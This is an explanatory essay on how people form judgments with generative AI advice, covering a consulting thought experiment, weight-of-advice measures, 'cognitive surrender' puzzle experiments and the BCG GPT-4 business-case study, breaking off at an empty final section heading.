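# How people form judgments when AI supplies the explanations, alternatives and rationales

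## Forming a judgment and approving one

Judgment formation is how a person reaches a view on what a situation is, what could be done about it and why one option is best. Psychologists and management researchers have long studied how people use advice in this process, but for most of that time the advice came from another person or from a program that returned a number. Generative AI systems can now write the whole argument, including what the evidence means, which options exist, which one to take and why. The person in charge can still work the matter out themselves or can approve what the AI has written, and the document that reaches the client may look the same either way.

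### One question, two consultants

In an invented case, a furniture retailer with shops in one country asks a consulting firm whether to expand into a neighboring country. In a 2026 essay on what clients pay consultants for, Moshtagi and Kapoor list entering a new country among the decisions that typically have no clear right answer and may take years to show results.

Ines, a consultant, works on the question herself. She reads the retailer's accounts, the online orders that already come from across the border, shop rents, and the history of a rival that entered four years ago and pulled out. Halfway through, she decides the client's question is too coarse and the real issue is how large an entry the retailer could afford to lose. She compares twenty shops, ten shops, online sales only, and the purchase of a local chain. She settles on ten shops, forecasts sales of 130 million euros in the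 third year, writes down her reasons and signs.

Tom, a colleague, gives the same files to an AI system and asks for a recommendation. The system returns an interpretation of the evidence, three options (twenty shops, ten shops, online only), a recommendation for ten shops with reasons, and a sales forecast of 140 million. He reads it through and finds it sensible. The forecast seems slightly high to him, so he lowers it to 130 million and signs.

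Both reports recommend ten shops and forecast 130 million. The work behind them divides into eight steps.

| Step | What Ines does | What Tom does |
|---|---|---|
| Framing the question | Turns "should we enter?" into "how much could we afford to lose?" | Passes on the client's wording and accepts the AI's reading of it |
| Selecting evidence | Chooses what to read and goes looking for the rival's history | Hands over the files and sees the facts that the AI's text picks out |
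| Interpreting it | Works out what the orders and the rival's exit mean for demand | Reads an interpretation and finds it plausible |
| Generating alternatives | Draws up four | Receives three |
| Weighing them | Compares cost, risk and gain | Follows a comparison already on the page |
| Choosing | Picks ten shops | Agrees to ten shops |
| Justifying | Writes the reasons that moved her | Takes over the AI's reasons |
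| Confirming | Signs her own conclusion | Changes one figure and signs |

Most consultants move back and forth between the rows of the table, as Ines did when she reframed the question after reading some of the evidence. Moshtagi and Kapoor name three parts of a consultant's judgment: deciding the scope of the analysis, interpreting the evidence and recommending a course of action. These correspond roughly to framing, interpreting and choosing. Tom did little of any of them. He contributed almost entirely to the last row, final confirmation, where a person with authority approves, changes or rejects a proposed decision. That makes him a "human in the loop" in the everyday sense, though what the law requires of such a person is a separate matter.

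The order of the steps matters because care at a later step cannot make up for something missed earlier. Suppose the best move was to buy the local chain, which was not among Tom's three options. He could study those options for a week and never find it. He would have to generate alternatives himself.

Tom's approach is not always worse. The AI might have listed an option that Ines missed, and she might have misread the rival's exit. Many people work somewhere between these two approaches. Li and Su (2026), in *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers*, mention a teacher who adopts the wording of an AI draft after reaching the underlying judgment independently. That teacher's text could be identical to one that a colleague had copied without making the judgment first.

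### A finished judgment in place of a score

Managers had software to advise them long before chatbots. An older forecasting program would have given Tom one figure, 140 million. He would have had to work out for himself whether sales were the right thing to forecast, what else the retailer could do, and how to defend the choice to the client's board. A score or a forecast is an input to one or two of the eight steps.

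Kang (2026), in *Rethinking Professional Information Processing in the Age of Generative AI*, uses the term "judgment-embedded outputs" for what Tom received. Earlier decision-support systems presented computations or structured recommendations, whereas a generative system delivers a finished professional judgment and an argument in ordinary language that looks like expert reasoning. Kang expects the argument itself to influence the professional's thinking and calls this "argumentative anchoring". The proposal is theoretical, and Kang offers no experiment to support it.

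The contrast with older systems is probably slightly overstated. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) cites work from 1998 in which people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they believed it came from an "expert system" than when they believed it came from a human. Machines that argue, or seem to, are therefore not new, but their arguments now cover more of the decision, and users can get one for almost any case by asking.

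The user can also ask again. Tom could question the forecast, get a new paragraph defending it and feel reassured. Li and Su warn that repeated agreement within one conversation is not independent corroboration, since the second answer may only rephrase the unsupported inference in the first.

Readers also can't tell from a finished text how much work went into it. In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) uses "interpretive appearance" to mean the gap between the finished form of a text and any public trace of how materials, counterevidence and revisions shaped the judgment. Jing's example is a historical report in which every citation is genuine and every fact is correct, but the central causal claim repeats an earlier scholar's view and nobody has tested it against the primary sources. Similarly, every rent and sales figure in Tom's report might be right even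 though nobody asked whether the rival failed for reasons that apply to this retailer. Ines's report could show as little of her work if she threw away her notes, but unlike Tom, she has notes to keep.

### Reliance and its errors

Reliance means letting an AI's output change one's interpretation, choice or justification. Merely reading the output does not count. Li and Su likewise hold that a teacher who consults the system but rejects its advice has not relied on it.

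Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured one or both. Both terms describe behaviour. One explanation for over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own checking. Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person sees on their later judgments, whether or not that answer came from a machine. Tom saw 140 million before he had an estimate of his own, so his corrected figure of 130 million may still be anchored to it.

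In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) question the usual way of counting these errors. They point to experiments in which people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people relied on the AI too little. Yet when the experimenters went through the cases, most of the loss came from wrong advice that people had accepted, which the standard definition counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues therefore define reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's recommendation when it differs from her own. She over-relies if that probability is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information. Under this definition, a single bad result does not show over-reliance, since following a usually reliable adviser will sometimes end badly.

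I find neither version easy to apply to the furniture retailer.

Applying the standard definition requires knowing whether the advice was right, which may take years to establish and may never be clear. Estimating the probability requires many comparable decisions, but a retailer enters a given country only once. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds a difficulty specific to language models: it is unclear whether a user who accepts the AI's argument but not its recommendation has relied on it. The common measures are designed for a single recommendation that is either right or wrong. They also miss any influence on how the user frames the problem, which may have been the largest influence in Tom's case.

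### The weight of advice

For numerical estimates researchers have a more exact measure, the weight of advice. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose Tom had written down his own sales forecast of 100 million before he opened the AI's text. The AI advised 140 million, and his final forecast was 130 million. He moved three quarters of the way to the AI's figure, so the weight he gave its advice is (130 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.75. A weight of 0 would mean he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean he adopted the AI's figure.

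The measure comes from a procedure called the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes an estimate, sees advice and then estimates again. Logg and colleagues report that people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, although averaging their own estimate with that of one randomly chosen adviser (a weight of 0.5) would generally be more accurate. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, and all saw the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 among those told it came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those told it came from other people.

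More recent work has found that AI advice has a larger influence on judgments. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the pooled weight on a forecast from an "enterprise AI" was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). The pooling counts rounds more heavily when the first forecast and the advice were far apart, so the figure is not directly comparable with the averages in Logg and colleagues' experiments.

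Averages can also hide how individuals use advice. *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) models advice-taking as a mixture of three responses: people keep their estimate, switch to the advice or land somewhere between. An average weight on advice of 0.5 could mean that everyone compromised, or that half the people ignored the advice and the other half copied it.

All of this depends on the first estimate, and in the original story Tom never made one. The advice was 140 and his final figure was 130. If he would have said 60 on his own, the weight is 0.875; if 120, it is 0.5; and if 130, it is 0, meaning the AI had no effect on the number. His sense that 140 was a touch high cannot serve as a first estimate, because he had already seen the advice.

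If Tom had left the forecast at 140, the formula would give a weight of 1 for any first estimate except 140 itself, where it becomes zero divided by zero. But a weight of 1 describes someone who abandons a prior judgment, and Tom had none.

The same gap affects yes-or-no decisions. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, note that when people see the problem and the AI's advice together, agreement may mean that they took the advice or that they would have reached the same answer anyway. Recording people's decisions before they see the advice does not always solve this. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states that reliance cannot be inferred when the first decision matches the advice, and Guo and colleagues build the same condition into their definition of reliance.

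Tejeda and colleagues found a partial way around the problem. They had people classify noisy images, sometimes with an AI's help and sometimes without. They used the unaided answers to estimate each person's ability and each image's difficulty, and from those estimates they inferred what the person would probably have answered without help. The inferred reliance patterns closely tracked those in a second experiment, where people gave an answer before getting the AI's help. But the method needs many similar decisions with known answers, which a single market-entry decision doesn't provide.

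In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided first and saw the advice afterwards. But Tejeda and colleagues observe that many real workflows skip the first decision, because showing the recommendation at once saves time. If Tom had recorded his view before seeing the AI's text, it would have supplied the missing number.

### Why a right answer does not settle it

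Suppose that the ten shops do well. It would be natural to conclude that both consultants judged soundly, but the result cannot support that. Raees and Papangelis set out every combination of a right or wrong first decision, right or wrong advice and a right or wrong final decision. Four of the eight end in a right final decision:

- The person was right, the advice was right, and the person stayed put.
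- The person was wrong, the advice was right, and the person switched.
- The person was right, the advice was wrong, and the person held out.
- The person was wrong, the advice was wrong, and the person still ended up right.

The oldest scoring method in their review labels all four "appropriate reliance". Tom's history is not on the list because its first entry is blank. Li and Su similarly note that uncritical copying can produce a correct decision by chance, and that a careful process can still produce a contestable one.

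Agreement on a decision also does not imply agreement on the reasons. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two by giving 121 people advice on eight everyday dilemmas. One AI adviser matched only the decision that a participant's values favoured, one matched only the values in its reasons and recommended the opposite decision, and one matched both. When participants chose which adviser to ask, they most often picked the one that matched only in its reasons, in 40% of selections. The dilemmas were personal, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone followed the advice. Still, the participants distinguished between a decision and the reasons given for it.

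The separation has practical consequences for the retailer. Suppose Ines recommended ten shops mainly because of the online orders, while the AI's text in Tom's report relied on the rival's departure. If the rival comes back a year later, Ines's main reason still holds, but the reason in Tom's report no longer does, and he has to work out whether he ever had another.

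## Reasoning puzzles with an AI that is sometimes wrong

The retailer's question has no answer key, so nobody can count how often people in Tom's position go wrong. Reasoning puzzles have known answers, so researchers can have some people solve them alone, give others an AI that answers correctly or one rigged to answer wrongly, and compare the scores.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint, Shaw and Nave (2026) used reasoning puzzles and an AI that was sometimes wrong in three experiments with 1,372 people. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands a limited task to a tool, such as a sum to a calculator, and keeps thinking about the problem.

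### The bat and the ball

The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short questions designed so that a wrong answer comes to mind first. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to work out how much the ball costs.

Most people think of 10 cents. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* quotes the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick, who explain that $1.10 splits naturally into $1 and 10 cents, and that 10 cents seems about the right size.

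Suppose a chatbot also answers 10 cents and explains that the bat accounts for $1 of the $1.10, which leaves 10 cents for the ball. The subtraction is correct, so someone who rereads only the explanation may find nothing wrong with it. The error appears when the reader checks the answer against the question. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat, at $1 more, costs $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20 instead of $1.10. A ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 add up correctly. This check takes a few seconds and needs only addition.

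### Right and wrong advice

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven reworded puzzles of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 121 to work alone and gave the other 238 access to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the questionnaire. Those with access could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one on each puzzle, with a short explanation either way.

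People opened the AI chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. Shaw told PsyPost that the researchers had not known how often anyone would use it (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*). When people did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8%. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong.

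The 79.8% may include people who would have given the wrong answer without the AI. The rigged answer was the mistake people tend to make unaided, and the group without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong. The researchers did not record a first answer before the chat opened, so someone who had already settled on 10 cents and then read "10 cents" on the screen counts as having followed the AI.

Random assignment allows a rough correction. Setting the AI to be wrong lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If the AI made no difference when the chat stayed closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they opened it (14.3 / 0.528). In 100 consultations of the faulty AI, people followed it about 80 times, and in roughly 27 of those they would otherwise have been right. In most of the others, they would probably have been wrong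 anyway.

That is still a large effect for a tool people were free to ignore. Across their pooled experiments, Shaw and Nave classify 73.2% of consultations with a faulty AI as surrender, but that figure must include many cases where people would have made the same mistake without the AI.

People who reported more trust in AI followed its wrong advice more often, and those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence followed it less often.

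The second experiment, with 485 people, added a 30-second time limit for some of them. The limit lowered accuracy with and without AI. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people under the limit got 71.3% of puzzles right when the chatbot was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

### Rewards and feedback

People may have had too little reason to check the AI's answers. In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received no such rewards or feedback. Everyone had access to the AI on all puzzles except one, which was placed at random and served as the comparison without AI.

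| | Correct without AI | Correct, AI right | Correct, AI wrong | Wrong advice rejected after opening the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 20.2% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 20.0% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 42.3% |

Rewards and feedback more than doubled the share of wrong advice that people rejected. Shaw and Nave conclude that surrender can be changed, which seems right. But although people with rewards and feedback did better across the board, there is no sign that wrong advice reduced their accuracy any less. They got 64.2% right without AI and 45.5% when the AI was wrong, a drop of 18.7 points, compared with 11.7 points for the others. The figures without AI rest on one puzzle per person, so the difference between the two drops could easily be chance.

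The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The distinction matters for consultants because they have plenty of incentive to be right but rarely learn within seconds that the AI was wrong.

### How AI access changes confidence

A blog essay, *In the AI Era, Reviewing Is Not Independent Judgment*, reports that people with access to AI were 11.7 percentage points more confident and that the increase persisted after wrong answers. The 11.7-point figure comes only from the first experiment in Shaw and Nave's paper, where people rated their overall confidence once, after all seven puzzles. The average was 77.0% with AI and 65.3% without.

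Confidence did not fall significantly as the number of faulty puzzles rose, but a single rating can't show how anyone felt after a particular wrong answer. The third experiment is better evidence because participants rated their confidence after every puzzle. The increase was smaller, from 77.5% without AI to 82.2% with it, and confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles where the AI was right and those where it was wrong.

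Some of the extra confidence was justified, because people did better with AI overall. In the first experiment, they got about 51% of the puzzles right when scores were averaged over right and wrong advice, roughly 5 points more than people without AI, but their confidence rose by more than twice as much.

More seriously, people were equally confident whether the AI was right or wrong. People usually check only the answers they feel unsure about, and on a puzzle like the bat and the ball, a slight doubt about the obvious answer is often the first warning. If wrong advice leaves someone as sure as right advice does, she can't use her doubts to find the answers that need checking. For example, if she reviews only the answers she is less than 80% sure of, she will review good and bad advice at about the same rate, and she will review nothing if the AI raises her confidence in every answer above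 80%.

People's confidence was still related to their accuracy. In the third experiment, a confidence rating 10 points higher went with 22% greater odds of a correct answer. But people could not tell from their confidence whether the AI had misled them.

### Event plans and a pause for reflection

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied a task closer to advisory work. They asked people to plan events such as a staff retreat and a dinner party, where many plans could be good.

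In the first of two studies, 200 people could request advice written by GPT-4. People with less confidence in themselves and more in the AI were more likely to request it. Afterwards, those who had taken advice were more confident in the AI, while those who had declined it were more confident in themselves. These changes might only reflect who chose to ask, so the second study randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in both the AI and themselves.

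The researchers had removed a key step from the AI's plans. People who took or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. A missing step is harder to catch than a wrong price for a ball because every sentence in the plan can be true.

Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, tested a way to make people question the advice. At a Chinese university, 342 students answered 24 multiple-choice questions on logic, data and the credibility of claims. All of them recorded a first answer. One group then finalised it alone, a second group consulted ChatGPT first, and a third consulted ChatGPT and then answered three questions before finalising:

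- What was their own reason for the answer, before relying on the AI?
- Which part of the AI's explanation had evidence behind it rather than just fluency?
- What would make them reject the recommendation?

Nobody rigged the chatbot, but it was wrong on a third of the questions.

| | Alone | ChatGPT | ChatGPT and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 65.8% | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Final confidence | 68.4 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
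| Wrong advice accepted | – | 62.4% | 39.7% |

Reflection added about 18 seconds per question. Ren reports that both groups with ChatGPT usually agreed with it when it was right, so the students who reflected did not simply reject all of its answers.

In both studies, AI advice made people more confident in their own work. Ren's questions have correct answers, so we can check whether the students' added confidence was justified. On average, it mostly was. Students with ChatGPT and no reflection were 7.7 points more confident and 6.6 points more accurate than students working alone. The event planners' confidence is harder to justify because they had missed key information. A rise in confidence can therefore be reasonable on average even when people overlook important errors.

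Ren's results need caution because some of the published figures are inconsistent. The paper reports that, without reflection, students' final answers matched ChatGPT's on 59% of questions. ChatGPT was wrong on about a third of questions, and students accepted its wrong advice on 62.4% of those, which accounts for about 21 of the 59 points. That leaves 38 points for correct matches, and students could have added at most 13 more by rejecting wrong advice and answering correctly. Their accuracy therefore could not have exceeded 51%, yet the paper reports 72.4%. At least one figure must be wrong or mislabelled. Ren also finds that students underestimated how much they relied on the AI, but that result depends directly on the doubtful measure. A one-third error rate also seems high for GPT-5.4, the model Ren names, on short multiple-choice questions. The benefit of reflection may well be real,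 but I would want a replication before building a procedure on it.

### When deferring is reasonable

Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy. Their data give this some support. Although the AI was wrong about half the time, participants without time pressure or rewards still did slightly better with it than without it (51.9% against 46.9% in the second experiment and 49.6% against 42.4% in the third). Someone who solves 46% of the puzzles alone would, on average, do slightly better by copying a source that is right on 50%.

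The participants also didn't know that the chatbot was rigged. If ChatGPT had usually been reliable for them, they had reason to expect far better than 50% accuracy. By the standard of Guo and colleagues' rational decision-maker, much of what Shaw and Nave call surrender might not be over-reliance.

The defence is weaker for the people who received rewards and feedback. They scored 64.2% alone, so an AI that was right half the time was less accurate than their own judgment, and the feedback gave them a chance to find this out. With AI available they scored 63.3%, so access did not improve their accuracy overall. They still followed 57.7% of the wrong advice they consulted, though they had only seven puzzles in which to learn how reliable the AI was.

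People can also check an answer before accepting it. A check is worth making when its cost is lower than

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss from the error

If we count only the 20-cent reward and not the lottery, checking is worth 10 cents when the AI is wrong half the time and the check always works. That is a fair return for a few seconds of addition. If the AI is wrong one time in twenty, checking is worth 1 cent, and copying the answer is sensible. But if the furniture retailer would lose 20 million euros on a bad entry, and a review would catch half of all serious errors, the review is worth up to 500,000 euros at the same one-in-twenty error rate. So even when an AI is reliable enough to justify copying its answers to puzzles, its answers in advisory work may still be worth checking.

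However, the calculation requires an error rate. A calculator has a long record on the same kind of task, but an AI that recommends market entries may have no record on similar cases, and good performance on other tasks is only a rough guide. Shaw and Nave add that users may not know when or why they have deferred, in which case they can hardly be following a policy.

Habitually deferring to an AI may also weaken people's own skills over time. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI retained less mathematical knowledge, and argues that calculators and spreadsheets did not have this effect because students still had to do the reasoning themselves. If something similar happens to analysts, habitual deference could make them worse at spotting the AI's mistakes, even if each decision to defer is sensible.

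### What the puzzles leave out

The experiments are a poor guide to how often people go wrong in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave chose puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and made the AI give that answer about half the time. This is a good way to find out what people do with bad advice, but participants' accuracy depended on how often the researchers made the AI fail.

The puzzles also cover only part of a decision. The question is already framed and the evidence selected, and participants don't have to come up with business options. A participant can let the AI do the reasoning and supply the answer, but she can't make Tom's mistake of accepting a list that leaves out the local chain. The event-planning study, with its missing step, comes closer, but its participants weren't professionals and had no client to answer to.

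Consultants have some advantages over these participants, including knowledge of the industry and colleagues who read their drafts. Shaw and Nave suggest that personal accountability might change the results, but they did not test this. But consultants have no check as simple as adding up the prices of the bat and the ball. To check the AI's claim about why the rival failed, Tom might have to redo much of the analysis he had hoped to avoid.

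## Consultants given GPT-4 for a business case it got wrong

In 2023 Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a large management consultancy, let some of its consultants use GPT-4 on a business case and compared their answers with those of colleagues working without AI. The case resembled the firm's client work, but it had a correct answer and was designed so that GPT-4 would miss it on a first attempt. We can therefore count how often professionals gave wrong advice in their own field, which we can't do for the furniture retailer.

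BCG collected the data, and researchers from four business schools helped design the experiment and analysed the results with colleagues at the firm. Their working paper came out in September 2023, when, as Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) points out, there was almost no rigorous field evidence on how generative AI affected professional work. *Organization Science* published the final version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The "frontier" separates tasks that AI does well from tasks it does badly. It is "jagged" because two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it.

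### Who took part and what they did

BCG's chief executive emailed all of the firm's individual-contributor consultants, most of whom are early in their careers. Of the 852 who filled in an enrolment survey, 758 took part, about 7% of BCG's consultants at that level. Each spent five hours on the experiment in May or June 2023. Taking part in earnest counted towards annual bonuses, and BCG told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top fifth. The consultants had more at stake than the 20 cents per puzzle in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, but they all had the same incentives, so we can't tell from the results how much the incentives mattered.

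The researchers randomly assigned 385 people to develop a new product and 373 to solve the business case. Everyone first did a task similar to their assigned one without AI, which gave a baseline for their ability. The business-case group's baseline task was to advise a company on which of its three distribution channels to concentrate on.

For the main task, the researchers randomly divided each group into three arms. One worked without AI. Another had GPT-4, then the most capable model available, through a chat platform that recorded every exchange. The third had the same platform plus an overview of how to write good prompts. Using GPT-4 was optional, but 97.6% of those with access used it at least once.

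### The case of the three brands

The business case concerned Kleding, a fictional company with three brands: Kleding Man, Kleding Woman and Kleding Kids. Its chief executive wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue if he could pick only one. The consultants had up to an hour to write him a note of 500 to 750 words. They had to name a brand, support the choice with data or quotations from interviews, and suggest ways to improve the brand.

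The consultants worked from two sources. A spreadsheet gave financial results for each brand and was designed to look comprehensive, so a consultant could choose a brand from the figures and feel finished. Notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed what the figures meant. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) explain in the working paper of the same title that the two sources together led to a different conclusion from the one GPT-4 would give. GPT-4 would give the wrong answer even with the interviews in the prompt, so missing information was not the problem.

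This example uses invented figures to show how the trap might work. The spreadsheet shows that Kids grew from 40 to 55 million euros in three years, while Woman grew from 100 to 103 million and Man shrank, so Kids looks like the obvious choice. But in the interviews, a sales manager mentions that 14 million of the Kids revenue comes from a new school-uniform contract that ends next spring, and a buyer complains that Woman's best sellers run out halfway through every season. Without the contract, Kids has grown by only 1 million. Woman has customers it can't serve, and selling a tenth more would bring in about 10 million.

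The case requires both the interviews and the spreadsheet. The interviews explain the growth in Kids, but only the spreadsheet shows how large Woman is and how much a 10% increase there would be worth, so a note could quote both employees accurately and still recommend Kids.

*How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's own account of the experiment, mentions two ways to solve the real case. Consultants could work out the nuances themselves or prompt GPT-4 to think the problem through more carefully.

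### Nineteen points or 23 percent

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time spent | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Accounts of the experiment give the drop in accuracy as either 19 percentage points or 23%, and both are correct. Across the two arms with GPT-4, 65.2% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without AI. The difference is 19.3 percentage points, a relative drop of 23%. Candelon and colleagues use the relative figure, writing that people with GPT-4 performed 23% worse. The body of the 2026 paper uses the difference in percentage points, but its abstract describes people with AI as "19% less likely" to be right, which omits the word "points" and makes the effect sound smaller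 than it was.

The share of consultants who chose the wrong brand was 15.5% without GPT-4 and 34.8% with it, so most of those with GPT-4 still chose the right one.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, opening the faulty chatbot on a puzzle lowered people's scores by an estimated 27 points. Nearly all the BCG consultants used GPT-4, and they scored 19 points lower as a group. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but knowing the field clearly did not prevent the consultants' loss. Being good at this kind of case did not prevent it either, since Candelon and colleagues report that even the consultants who did best on the baseline task performed 17% worse with GPT-4.

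### Eighteen tasks where GPT-4 helped

The other half of the consultants had 90 minutes to complete 18 tasks for an imaginary footwear company, taking a new shoe from first idea to launch. They listed at least ten ideas for a neglected market or sport, picked one, divided the market into segments, and wrote slogans, a press release and a memo explaining to employees why the shoe would beat its competitors. The researchers had chosen these tasks because GPT-4 could produce useful answers from simple prompts.

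The consultants with GPT-4 did better on every type of task. Graders who didn't know who had used AI scored work done without it at an average of 4.4 out of 10. Work done with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, or 5.9 if the consultant had also received the overview, an average gain of about 32%. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12.2% more tasks and reached the last one about 25% sooner.

The 40% quality gain that many articles cite comes from the 2023 publications. The working paper used two graders per answer, while the journal version used three and reported a smaller gain. Still, the gain depends little on which graders are used. When product-design specialists marked the same work for the journal version, they found gains of 36% and 39% in the two groups given GPT-4. When design specialists rated only the creativity of each shoe idea, the gains were 12% and 14%.

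The working paper also reports that consultants in the bottom half on the baseline task improved by 43% and those in the top half by 17%. These figures compare consultants' scores on the shoe task with their own earlier scores on a drink task. People who score unusually low on one test tend to score closer to the average on the next, so part of the difference would probably have appeared without AI. GPT-4 may well have helped weaker consultants more, but the two percentages exaggerate the difference.

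Candelon and colleagues found that, on these tasks, consultants ranked about 17 percentile points lower in quality for every 10% by which their answers departed from GPT-4's draft. This is a correlation, and the consultants who edited most may have started from poorer drafts, but it gives little support to the idea that conscientious professionals always improve the AI's text.

The shoe ideas of consultants with GPT-4 were 41% less diverse as a group than those of consultants without it, a drawback that individual grades don't measure. If the furniture retailer asked three firms for options and all three relied on the same model, it might pay each of them for much the same list.

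### Well-argued notes for the wrong brand

For the Kleding case, the researchers measured the quality of the argument separately from whether the answer was correct. BCG consultants who hadn't taken part and business-school students graded the notes from 1 to 10 for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence. The graders did not know which brand was correct, like a client or a partner at the firm judging a recommendation.

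They rated the notes that consultants had written with GPT-4 higher, by 1.0 points without the overview and 1.5 points with it. This held both among notes that recommended the right brand and among notes that recommended the wrong one.

| Coherence of the note | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right brand | 6.0 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| Wrong brand | 5.3 | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The GPT-4 figures in this second table are approximate. Each is the average without AI plus the effect that Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated after adjusting for differences between consultants.

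By these estimates, a wrong note written with GPT-4 scored about a point higher than a right note written without it. A partner who received one of each and trusted the better-argued note would probably have sent the client the wrong advice.

Without AI, right notes scored 0.6 points higher for coherence than wrong ones, so coherence was at least a weak sign that a note was right. In the arm with GPT-4 and no overview, wrong notes were estimated to score higher than right ones, but that reversal could easily be chance. Only 20 consultants without AI and 35 in that arm chose the wrong brand, so the estimates for wrong notes have wide margins of error. The overall preference for notes written with GPT-4 is much more certain because it is based on all the notes.

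The working paper called this score "recommendation quality". The journal version calls it "subjective coherence quality", which is a better name, because a recommendation to invest in the wrong brand isn't a good one, however well it reads. The old name also reflects many readers' habit of taking a clear note as evidence that its writer understood the case. That made some sense before AI, when a consultant who could explain clearly how the interviews changed the figures had usually understood them, but a consultant with GPT-4 can produce a clear note without understanding the case.

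Many consultants told Candelon and colleagues that they had found GPT-4's rationale very convincing. These conversations were informal, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers the rationale caused. Candelon and colleagues also say that GPT-4 came up with the rationale only after making its recommendation. If so, a consultant who checked only whether the reasons supported the recommended brand was checking an argument made to fit a choice GPT-4 had already made.

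### What the overview and the warnings changed

The overview lasted about half an hour. Instructors presented good practices for using GPT-4, demonstrated them on a sample task, and let the consultants try them on the baseline task they had just finished. According to Candelon and colleagues, the people assigned to the business case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the instructors cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems.

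Of these consultants, 60.0% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had received no overview. The 10.6-point difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), so the overview may not have done any harm. But a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published percentages, runs from 22 points worse to 1 point better, so the overview, with its warnings, is very unlikely to have helped much.

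Candelon and colleagues suggest that training made people overconfident in their ability to use GPT-4. A slightly different possibility is that the overview mainly led people to use more of what GPT-4 wrote, which helped with the shoe task and hurt with the Kleding case. This fits the results for the shoe task, where the overview improved scores and the working paper found that people who had received it kept more of GPT-4's wording. Consultants with the overview also finished the Kleding case about five minutes sooner than those with GPT-4 alone. However, the researchers measured copying only for the shoe task, and they point out that someone may keep a text unchanged because she has already refined it through several careful prompts.

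The experiment did not test warnings alone, because no arm received the caution without the lessons in prompting. The caution was also general, and a consultant told "Don't rely on this too much" still doesn't know which sentence to doubt. Ren's reflection questions gave students something specific to do, such as stating their own reason for an answer. The two experiments are very different and some of Ren's figures are doubtful, but a warning that sets a specific task seems more promising than a general one.

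### What one case can show

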